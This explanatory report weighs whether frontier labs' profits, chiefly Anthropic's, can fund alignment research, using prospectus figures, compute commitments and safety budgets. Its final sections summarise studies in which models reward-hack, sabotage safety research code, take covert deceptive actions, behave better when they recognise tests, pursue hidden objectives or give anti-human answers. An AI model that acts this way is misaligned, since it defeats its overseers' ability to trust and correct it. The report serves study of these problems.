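# Can a frontier AI lab's commercial profits fund alignment research that outcompetes developers who deprioritise safety?

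## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Some of them, most prominently Anthropic and OpenAI, started out with safety as a stated main purpose. In this report, "safety-minded lab" means a company that started with that stated purpose, regardless of how it has behaved since.

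OpenAI sells access to its models through ChatGPT, and Anthropic does so through Claude. People in and around both companies defend these sales partly on safety grounds. They argue that a lab that makes a lot of money can pay for research into keeping AI systems under control and still match rivals that spend little on it. Critics reply that competition pushes every lab to cut this research, and that a rich, safety-minded lab mostly leads all labs to develop AI faster.

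Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Anthropic's 2023 strategy essay, *Core views on AI safety*, illustrates the difficulty with chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's. Safety spending is a wider category that also includes testing, safeguards, security and the prevention of misuse. A lab can double its safety spending without hiring another alignment researcher, so it matters which of the two budgets it quotes.

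Askell and Carlsmith set out Anthropic's current version of the claim in *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, which the company uses in training to shape Claude's behaviour. They call Anthropic's position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they argue, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Commercial success supports this bet in two ways, by letting Anthropic do research on frontier models and by giving it more influence over policy and industry norms.

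### Five premises

For the claim to hold, five things have to be true at once:

1. The lab earns enough.
2. It spends a meaningful part of the money on alignment research.
3. The money buys results.
4. The lab keeps pace with rivals that spend less on safety.
5. The results change what the most powerful AI systems are like, whoever builds them.

"Earns enough" is harder to define than it seems. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research ("adjusted" versions leave out items such as pay in shares). Alignment researchers' salaries and compute (the chips and data-centre time that a lab uses to train, study and run its models) are therefore deducted before any profit appears, and a lab with no profit can do plenty of alignment research as long as investors cover the shortfall. Commercial success could make the research easier to sustain, because a lab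 that lives on its customers' money doesn't have to persuade a new investor every year that the research is worth having.

A lab can earn profits without spending them on alignment, though. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. But the directors' duty doesn't specify what percentage to spend on that purpose, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Because companies write prospectuses to sell shares, this is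 weak evidence of what Anthropic will do and better evidence of what it thinks shareholders want to hear.

The claim also depends on what counts as alignment research. Anthropic sorts its research into capabilities (making models better at any task), alignment capabilities (training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless) and alignment science (finding out whether those methods really work). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, falls into the second category. Because RLHF also made chatbots far more pleasant to use, safety researchers have argued over whether it was safety research, though Anthropic says it was. A lab could therefore pass the spending test if work like RLHF is included but fail under a stricter definition.

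Whether more funding would solve alignment depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows. Anthropic's essay describes a range of possibilities. If alignment is easy, existing methods are already largely sufficient and more funding changes little. If it is essentially unsolvable, no budget produces a safe system, and research can at most provide evidence strong enough to persuade the world to stop AI development. Funding could make the most difference between these extremes, where a large scientific effort could change the outcome and where Anthropic expects its own research to matter most.

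Whether a safety-focused lab can keep pace depends on the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a model safer. If the tax is large, developers who skip it pull ahead, and the others start cutting safety work because their rivals do or might, a process called the race to the bottom. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argued that a lab that chooses its measures well can get large safety benefits with a very small tax. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Even a lab with no alignment tax may struggle to stay ahead, however. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a follower catch up cheaply and so shortens the lead, the time by which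 the leader's best model is ahead of a rival's.

The last premise is the easiest to forget. Suppose Anthropic made Claude perfectly trustworthy, and a year later another company released a stronger model that used none of that work. The claim would then have failed even though the research had succeeded.

If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%. But they aren't independent. A lab that keeps pace will probably also earn well, which raises the combined chance. Other premises make each other less likely, because money spent on alignment can't be spent on keeping pace, and a lab that gives away its safety methods loses any advantage they gave it with customers.

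### Three meanings of "outcompete"

Outcompeting a developer that deprioritises safety can mean doing better alignment research than it does, winning its customers, or setting a standard that it and everyone else follow.

Any lab with a serious alignment team does better alignment research than a developer that deprioritises safety, since that developer by definition puts little into it, but the better research alone doesn't change the other developer's models.

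Nor does good research guarantee commercial success. By the spring of 2022 Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude, and it chose to use the model for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT later that year and won over the public, though other factors may help explain its success. Conversely, a company can win customers on price, speed and distribution without learning anything about alignment.

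A safety standard can spread without its inventor leading the market, since anyone can copy a published method. RLHF spread this way, but it also made products better, so its success is weak evidence of whether developers would adopt a safety measure that made their products worse or more expensive to build. Competitors may also copy a market leader's product features without copying its safety work.

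The hopeful version of standard-setting is called a race to the top, in which one developer's safety practice pushes others to match it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson used the phrase for an effort to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to make safety something labs compete on. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky described three ways that such a race, or a substitute for it, might come about. A lab can develop cheap safety measures and get others to adopt them. It can attract better recruits by behaving responsibly, which puts pressure on competitors. And it can use its access to powerful models to tell the world what they are capable of. Revenue helps with all three but guarantees none, because each depends on decisions by people outside the lab. Standard-setting is still the meaning of "outcompetes"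 that counts for the claim, because winning in research or in the market matters for safety at large mainly as a means to set standards, unless the safety-minded lab ends up building all of the most powerful systems itself.

### From donations to share sales

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no products, and its founders thought then that ideas would matter more than supercomputers. It raised $137 million in cash donations, plus cloud credits. By 2019 it had changed its mind about supercomputers and estimated that it would need around $10 billion, about seventy times its cash donations, to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (OpenAI, 2024, *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*). The company defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

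OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit's control, which it called a way to raise capital while still serving its mission. Investors could earn a return up to a limit, which was 100 times their stake for those in the first round, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also repeated that it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a competitive race in which safety would be hard to prioritise.

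OpenAI's argument in 2019 was about paying for work at the frontier of AI. Alignment research was one of three areas its hundred or so staff worked on, alongside capabilities and policy. OpenAI said it would concentrate on new technology rather than selling products, and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. A year later it was building its first product, because it had to show revenue to raise more capital. It says the product also taught it how different safety in the real world is from safety in the lab. OpenAI has since removed its profit cap. According to *Our structure*, the business is now a public benefit corporation, still controlled by the nonprofit, in which all stockholders share proportionally in any rise in value.

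Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict played a part. Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million from investors led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn to pay for research on large-scale models that would be steerable, interpretable and robust. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, expected to focus on research in the near term. The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

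### Why safety researchers would need a frontier model

A group that worries about powerful AI could study it without building it. Anthropic's 2023 essay is the fullest statement of why that wouldn't do. Large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes changing suddenly and unpredictably as they grow, and four more specific reasons follow:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and researchers can make little headway on them without such systems.
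- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to supervise its own training by written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other so that a person can judge.
- The aim is to make future models safe, so researchers have to see how methods and properties change with scale.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

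Anthropic argues in a footnote that paying to query another company's model is not enough for interpretability (working out what happens inside the network), fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which require working on the model itself.

The Constitutional AI reason is weaker now, because models well behind today's frontier are good enough for it, while the point about near-human systems is stronger. The footnote is also weaker, since outsiders can now study the internals of models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), though not those of the newest closed models. More importantly, all four are reasons for having access to frontier models, not for selling them. The argument for selling them depends on the price of compute, and a government could meet the same need by paying for the compute or requiring labs to open their models to outside researchers.

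Anthropic admits to "a difficult trade-off" here. Safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier and slow down work that Anthropic considers vital. The company described its approach as a balancing act but gave no test for whether it had gone too far in either direction. It did promise to commit publicly to going beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards. Such commitments grew into what are now called safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes rules on which safeguards it will apply as its models reach stated danger levels.

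### Money now, alignment later

People who debate AI risk on internet forums often put the argument more bluntly. They argue for advancing AI now to gain money, expertise and standing, then using these for alignment when it matters most. In their view, people who refuse to take part avoid complicity but have few resources to put towards alignment.

The most careful forum version of the claim is Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). He wrote it before he joined Anthropic, and disclosed that his wife held significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He imagines a lab that is moderately competitive and much more concerned about alignment than its peers. Such a lab could make a lot of money and use it to support a lot of alignment work. It could try out security and governance practices that others would copy, since companies find it much easier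 to copy what already works than to experiment. It could also give people who worry about alignment the experience and credibility to be influential elsewhere. A lead of several months might help much more, if the lab saved that time for safety work at the critical moment.

Karnofsky doesn't need all five premises to hold in full. He thinks of it as more a playbook than a plan, in which measures that succeed a little still help a little. That is a fair reply to anyone who multiplies the premises' probabilities together. In his version, however, the lab has only a small effect on the speed of AI progress on the condition that it releases nothing more advanced than what others have already released. He thought big profits were still possible under that rule.

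Karnofsky also supplies the best objection. Until AI systems are actually dangerous, a lab always has a case for moving fast and putting fundraising first so that it can stay relevant and do good later. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab means this, and Karnofsky saw no failsafe way to decide how far to trust its leaders. The strategy has immediate downsides, and its later benefits depend on the decisions of whoever is running the lab by then.

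### Why Meta and Baidu

The argument requires that some rivals don't want to slow down. If every developer privately wanted to, the sensible course would be an agreement, and a lab that raced would be part of the problem. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and that they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew because their chances of winning would improve.

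Around 2023, Meta and Baidu became shorthand for developers who deprioritise safety. Meta stood for the rival that could outspend a safety-minded lab, because it had an enormous advertising business to pay for its models. It also published the weights of many of them, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Baidu, the Chinese search company, unveiled one of the first Chinese answers to ChatGPT in March 2023. It stood for competitors beyond the reach of American law and public opinion, in a country where many forum writers assumed developers took even less interest in safety. The shorthand may not describe either company accurately.

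The belief in an unrestrained rival also affects what a safety-minded lab will do by itself. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry slows down too.

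## Do safety-minded labs earn enough to pay for alignment research?

By autumn 2026, Anthropic's revenue from customers covered nearly all its costs, including research. The company also had more than $100 billion in the bank, but most of that came from investors, and it had promised several times as much to the companies that supply its computers. To judge whether Anthropic earns enough, it helps to distinguish four kinds of money.

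Revenue is what customers pay the lab. Operating profit is revenue minus running costs, or an operating loss if the costs are larger. Cash flow is the money moving in and out of the lab's bank accounts. It differs from profit because some bills are due months after the work, and some costs never involve cash. Investor capital is money people put in for a stake in the company. It is neither revenue nor profit, but it pays for research just as well.

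Research is an operating expense, so every extra dollar spent on alignment reduces operating profit by a dollar. American accounting rules require labs to record most research spending in the year it occurs, even if the results take a decade to become useful. A lab that reports a large profit could therefore have spent more on research but chose not to.

### Why the first-half figures differ so much

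Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year the company had revenue of $16.3 billion, adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, operating cash flow of $3.93 billion and a loss of about $80 billion. These figures are compatible because each excludes different items.

| First half of 2026 | Amount | What it leaves out |
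|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | All costs |
| Operating result | $0.69 billion loss | Changes in the value of notes and other financing |
| Adjusted operating income | $1.62 billion | The above, plus pay in shares and non-cash charitable gifts |
| Operating cash flow | $3.93 billion | Non-cash costs, unpaid bills and purchases of equipment |
| Free cash flow | $3.45 billion | Non-cash costs and unpaid bills |
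| Net result | $80.75 billion loss | Nothing |

The operating loss is the best guide to whether customers cover the lab's costs. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports expenses of about $17 billion, including $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for staff, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Anthropic's customers paid for about 96% of its costs, up from about 35% a year earlier, when the company lost $2.14 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion. This is the strongest evidence for the first premise, since a lab that relied on investors for two-thirds of its spending came close to supporting itself within a year.

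The adjusted figure is $2.3 billion higher because it excludes pay in shares and some donations. Shareholders still bear the cost of new shares, because each one reduces the fraction of the company they own. Companies defend the adjustment on the grounds that no cash leaves the business. The adjustment is a particular problem for the argument about alignment because it leaves out part of the cost of any alignment researcher paid partly in shares.

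Cash flow is higher still, by another $2.3 billion. Franzen noted that Anthropic attributed the improvement partly to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. If Anthropic pays a June bill in July, the first half looks better and the second half looks worse. Equipment purchases were only $482 million, so free cash flow (operating cash flow minus those purchases) was nearly as high. Those purchases will rise. Tully reported that Anthropic has started buying chips for some data centres instead of renting everything, and chips and other gear make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. When a company buys a chip, the cash leaves at once, but the cost is deducted from profit gradually over the chip's working life. Anthropic's cash flow could therefore soon look worse than its profit, the reverse of early 2026.

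The $80 billion loss is weak evidence of whether Anthropic can afford research, because about $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and of similar financing. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 under a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and those shares rise in value from $100 to $300. The company now owes the investor shares worth $300, so its accountants record a $200 loss even though no cash has left the company. Anthropic's loss was so large because its valuation had risen sharply. Mowshowitz added that the notes had in practice already converted.

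Investors record the same change as a gain. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Research spending also explains Anthropic's operating loss. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of the computing bill went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which is consistent with that share. His figure of $9.7 billion for research computing, however, exceeds the whole computing bill and may be the entire research budget, including salaries. Subtracting the $2.4 billion from the total computing bill leaves around $6.5 billion for research. Without that spending,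 Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of almost $6 billion, so it already gives up a very large amount of profit for research. Only part of that research was alignment research, though, and work that makes models more capable lowers profit in the same way.

### A loss in the third quarter

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November in an amended prospectus. Revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, when it had grown 144%. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

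In its filing, Anthropic gave two main reasons for its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company had rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its multi-year contracts, and it had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after counting share-based pay as an expense.

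Adjusted operating income rose slightly to $2.5 billion but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue. Lower prices also played a part. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the two quarters, and she thought competitors' price cuts might be the reason.

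Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute shows how quickly a lab's finances can change. It rose from below 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, reports that compute spending then reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. That implies revenue of about $1.70 per dollar of compute. Anthropic's quarterly operating result changed by more than $1.5 billion between spring and summer, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety.

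### The November flotation

Anthropic went public at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares began trading on 19 November and closed just above $97.

Anthropic (2026) reported that its IPO raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who were selling. The first-day total was $81.3 billion, already the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It rose because the banks that ran the sale used their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately at the same price. Together the two sales brought the company about $117.6 billion before fees, more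 than three times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All of them make chips, help design them or rent out computers that run on them, so some of the $26 billion they invested will go back to them. Anthropic still gets the money, but the investment is weaker evidence of the company's value than the same sum from investors with nothing to sell to Anthropic.

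### How much compute has Anthropic promised to buy?

Anthropic gets most of its computing power under multi-year contracts. In October, Tully used the prospectus to add up seven contracts and found that Anthropic had promised to pay $630 billion, about 70% of which it can't cancel. Mowshowitz, who also read the prospectus, put the total at roughly $800 billion.

The estimates could differ this much because Anthropic had left the total blank. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the October prospectus gave it only as "more than $" followed by a gap. Tully counted the deals that Anthropic had listed as infrastructure service agreements and equipment leases. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*, had found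 the same $750 billion in an earlier draft, but up to $150 billion of that was for deals still under negotiation. Without those deals, the total is about $600 billion, close to Tully's figure. The gap between $630 billion and $800 billion is therefore probably made up of contracts outside Tully's seven, some of which Anthropic was still completing.

Anthropic filled in the blank a week later, in its 2 November amendment. It gave $895.4 billion for purchases and leases signed by the end of September or later, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total grew because Anthropic was still signing contracts. Its commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from about $111 billion in the draft to $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion in November.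 Both October counts were therefore too low within a fortnight. Tully's 70% still applies to his seven contracts, but the other contracts may have different terms.

Anthropic has $17 billion of quarterly revenue and has promised to pay $900.9 billion, but the payments run until 2045. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion, about half the total, by the end of 2030. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, but it pays only as they deliver the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

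The schedule is still demanding. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, it would come to about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due in that time. The commitments average about $106 billion a year to the end of 2030, and they don't include staff pay. Even if revenue grew by 20% a year, it would total only about $445 billion by the end of 2030, slightly less than the commitments for that period. At 50% a year it would total about $800 billion, and Anthropic has been growing much faster than that. With slow growth or none, Anthropic would have to draw on its reserves.

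Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. Kahn reported that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, little more than 1% of its commitments to suppliers. About 80% of its revenue depends on how much customers use the models, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. So far, though, existing customers have increased their spending. Rijo reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means they were spending around nine times as much as a year before. Dario Amodei has said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

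These contracts could either hurt or help alignment research. In a bad year Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers, and defaulting on some agreements could trigger defaults on others. It has no similar obligation to keep its alignment team at a given size, so research of every kind would be among the easier things to cut. But if demand fell, Anthropic would also have computers that it had already paid for and couldn't fill with customers, and letting alignment researchers use them would cost almost nothing extra. Whether the research suffered or benefited would depend on whether it was limited by salaries or compute, and on what the company's leaders wanted.

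### Customers' money and investors' money

Customers paid Anthropic $41 million in 2023. Revenue rose to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Including the first nine months of 2026, customers have paid it about $38 billion since the start of 2023. Investors had put in $141 billion before the flotation, by Mowshowitz's count, and then added $117.6 billion, bringing their total to nearly seven dollars for every dollar from customers.

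However, Anthropic has spent little of the investors' money. Mowshowitz estimated that $131 billion of the $141 billion was still on hand. Tully put cash and short-term investments lower, at $122 billion, perhaps because he left out some holdings. Nolan's figure for the end of September, $146.6 billion, is higher because it includes an undrawn credit line. After the flotation, the cash alone should come to around $240 billion, minus fees and whatever the company has spent since the summer.

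Customer revenue now covers Anthropic's current costs, while investors are funding a much larger expansion. The revenue supports the claim that commercial success funds research. The investment complicates that claim, because investors provided the money for growth, and Anthropic needs it mainly to back its compute contracts. The founders and an independent trust keep control of the company, so shareholders can't simply order it to cut research. But Anthropic may want to raise money again, and it would then have to consider what investors think.

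Customers and investors would not have paid this much for alignment research alone. Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million for safety research on large models. The company now takes in about $184 million from customers each day. At that rate, 0.2% of a year's revenue would give an alignment programme more money than the first round raised.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's accounts are similar. Cape Fear Advisors examined an OpenAI income statement that showed total costs of $34 billion, more than three times what the company thought in 2019 it would need to build AGI. Close to half of that $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its investors. OpenAI made an operating loss, so investors were still covering part of the cost of its research. Its net loss was roughly $40 billion larger than its operating loss, because it too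 had to revalue notes and shares as its valuation rose. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, by Josh You's estimate, while Anthropic's has been quadrupling.

These figures show that sales alone don't make a safety-minded lab self-supporting. OpenAI has one of the best-known products in the world and still depends on outside funding to cover its losses. Anthropic came close to breaking even by selling mainly to businesses that pay for what they use, but one year of extraordinary growth at one company is weak evidence for a general rule.

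Google DeepMind's models don't need to pay for themselves, because Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns the lab and can fund AI research from its other businesses, mainly advertising. Alphabet doesn't report a separate profit or loss for Google DeepMind, so outsiders can't tell whether the models do pay for themselves. Even in years when they lose money, an alignment team there can keep working as long as Alphabet's management wants it to. Any rich parent company can provide this security, whatever it thinks of safety, and Meta can do so with its own advertising profits.

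Google also sells computing power to Anthropic, including time on chips it designed. Some of the money from Claude's customers therefore goes to Google, which owns one of Anthropic's main rivals. Google presumably gets its own chips more cheaply than Anthropic does, because it doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin. A lab without such a parent company therefore has to earn more than its rival to do the same amount of research.

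### What would an extra $500 million a year do?

Suppose Anthropic had spent an extra $500 million a year on alignment research throughout 2026, and the research had brought in no extra revenue. Its costs would have been $250 million higher in the first half and $125 million higher in the third quarter.

| | Reported | With the extra spending |
|---|---|---|
| Operating result, first half | $693 million loss | $943 million loss |
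| Adjusted operating income, first half | $1.62 billion | $1.37 billion |
| Operating result, third quarter | $567 million loss | $692 million loss |
| Adjusted operating income, third quarter | $2.5 billion | about $2.4 billion |

The first-half operating loss grows by more than a third, but the change is small relative to revenue. The adjusted margin falls from about 10% to 8.4% in the first half, and by less than one percentage point in the third quarter. If Anthropic paid $200 million of the yearly $500 million in shares, adjusted income would fall by only $300 million a year, although the research would cost the same. The company could easily find the cash, since $500 million is less than three days of the compute payments due over the coming year.

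The real cost could be higher because compute was scarce in the third quarter, and Anthropic might have had to take chips from its customers instead of renting more. In the first half it earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If half of the $500 million were compute taken from customers, and that ratio held, Anthropic would give up about $1.7 billion of revenue a year. It would more likely take the chips from other research, which would slow its progress on capabilities.

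The extra spending could also lower Anthropic's share price, a concern the company didn't have before its shares began trading publicly in November 2026. At the third-quarter rate, adjusted income is about $10 billion a year, so the extra spending would reduce it by 5%. If Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation fell in proportion, shareholders would lose $75 billion. The actual fall would surely be far smaller, because investors value the company mostly for its growth, and better alignment might even help sales.

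## How much goes to alignment research, and what does the money buy?

American accounting rules require companies to report how much they spend on research, but not how much of that goes to alignment. Anthropic states its safety purpose on the opening pages of its prospectus but gives no spending figure for it there. Mowshowitz's list of ten main takeaways from the filing doesn't include a safety budget.

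The most useful public figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate comes from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

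Anthropic spent roughly $6.5 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, safety research used about $390 million of computing. If research kept the same share of the third quarter's compute bill, the safety portion for that quarter alone would be more than $400 million. Both sums are rough, because they assume that one week in July was typical and that Anthropic's engineers and accountants mean the same thing by "research".

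The 6% could understate or overstate the effort that goes into alignment research. According to *Anthropic: Claude Now Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't reflect the whole effort. A team of fifty people who read transcripts and design tests may use fewer chips than one large training run. But the 6% covers all safety work, so the share for alignment research alone may be much lower.

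Less information is available about the other two labs. OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to alignment in 2023. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests heavily in the work, but gives no amount. Google DeepMind's costs are included in Alphabet's.

### Teams without headcounts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on each of their safety research teams. OpenAI named eight subteams and projects, including interpretability, automating alignment and anti-scheming (stopping models from secretly pursuing goals of their own). Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability, a red team that looks for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards. Neither gave a number, and the published answers contain no headcount for Google DeepMind. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported "10+", but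 for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks.

Outside estimates have to fill these gaps with guesses. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. He listed organisations and estimated the staff at each, so the accuracy of his total depends on his guesses for the labs that don't publish figures. The total still gives a sense of scale. A field of that size could double its staff for less than Anthropic spends on compute in a month.

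### Where does alignment research stop?

Anthropic divides its research into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science, but projects can be hard to assign to a single category. It files debate under alignment capabilities because debate is a way of training models, and interpretability under alignment science because it helps check the results of that training. The company admits some of its work on honesty could go in either of those two categories.

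The boundary between alignment and capabilities research matters more for a budget. If a team stops a coding model from cheating on its tests, the model becomes more honest, which is an alignment result, and it also writes software that works, which customers will pay for. Anthropic argues that such work counts as safety research because later methods depended on it. Constitutional AI, for example, would not have been possible without RLHF. The history seems right, but the argument would let a lab count almost any improvement in reliability as safety research.

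Some safety spending goes to monitoring rather than research. According to ifeng, Anthropic's systems checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them. Other systems flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those. This spending is probably sensible, but it would keep safety's share of a lab's spending high even if the lab had stopped trying to learn anything new about alignment.

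Two proposals would make it easier to check whether labs are counting capabilities work as safety. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require labs to devote a minimum share of compute to safety and publish all the resulting code and outputs, with limited exceptions. Auditors wouldn't need to judge what counts as safety, because a lab would be reluctant to do valuable capabilities work that its rivals could read. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log every job they run on their chips, with its user, model and data, so that auditors can identify capabilities work. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, and that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the total Anthropic reported for safety.

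Publication looks like the better of the two for alignment because it removes the need to classify each project and lets other developers use the results.

### Results that needed a lab

Some alignment experiments are hard to do outside a frontier lab. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in environments that Anthropic had used to train Claude. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When asked to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented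 the other misbehaviour, though the model still cheated.

An outside group could have built artificial coding tests and seen something similar, but it couldn't have shown that the problem arises in a real frontier lab's environments. Showing this made the result useful to Anthropic, which adopted the remedy for Claude.

OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) reports that covert actions, such as withholding information that a user needed, fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. OpenAI had to supply the model, the training and access to the model's private reasoning. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which accounts for some of the improvement. It is therefore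 uncertain how much safer the model became in ordinary use.

The clearest evidence that access matters comes from an experiment that varied it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with the systems grading its answers, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams who didn't know this then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. One team is a small sample, and a more talented one might have succeeded, but the result fits Anthropic's claim that paying to query someone else's model isn't enough.

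A lab that grants access to an outside evaluator still controls how much of the evidence others see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, uses internal evidence to assess how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That motive is reasonable, but the redactions leave other researchers unable to check the work.

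### What people found outside

A surprising alignment result from 2025 needed only 6,000 training examples and a paid service open to any developer. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The resulting model gave malicious or anti-human answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a class on security, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

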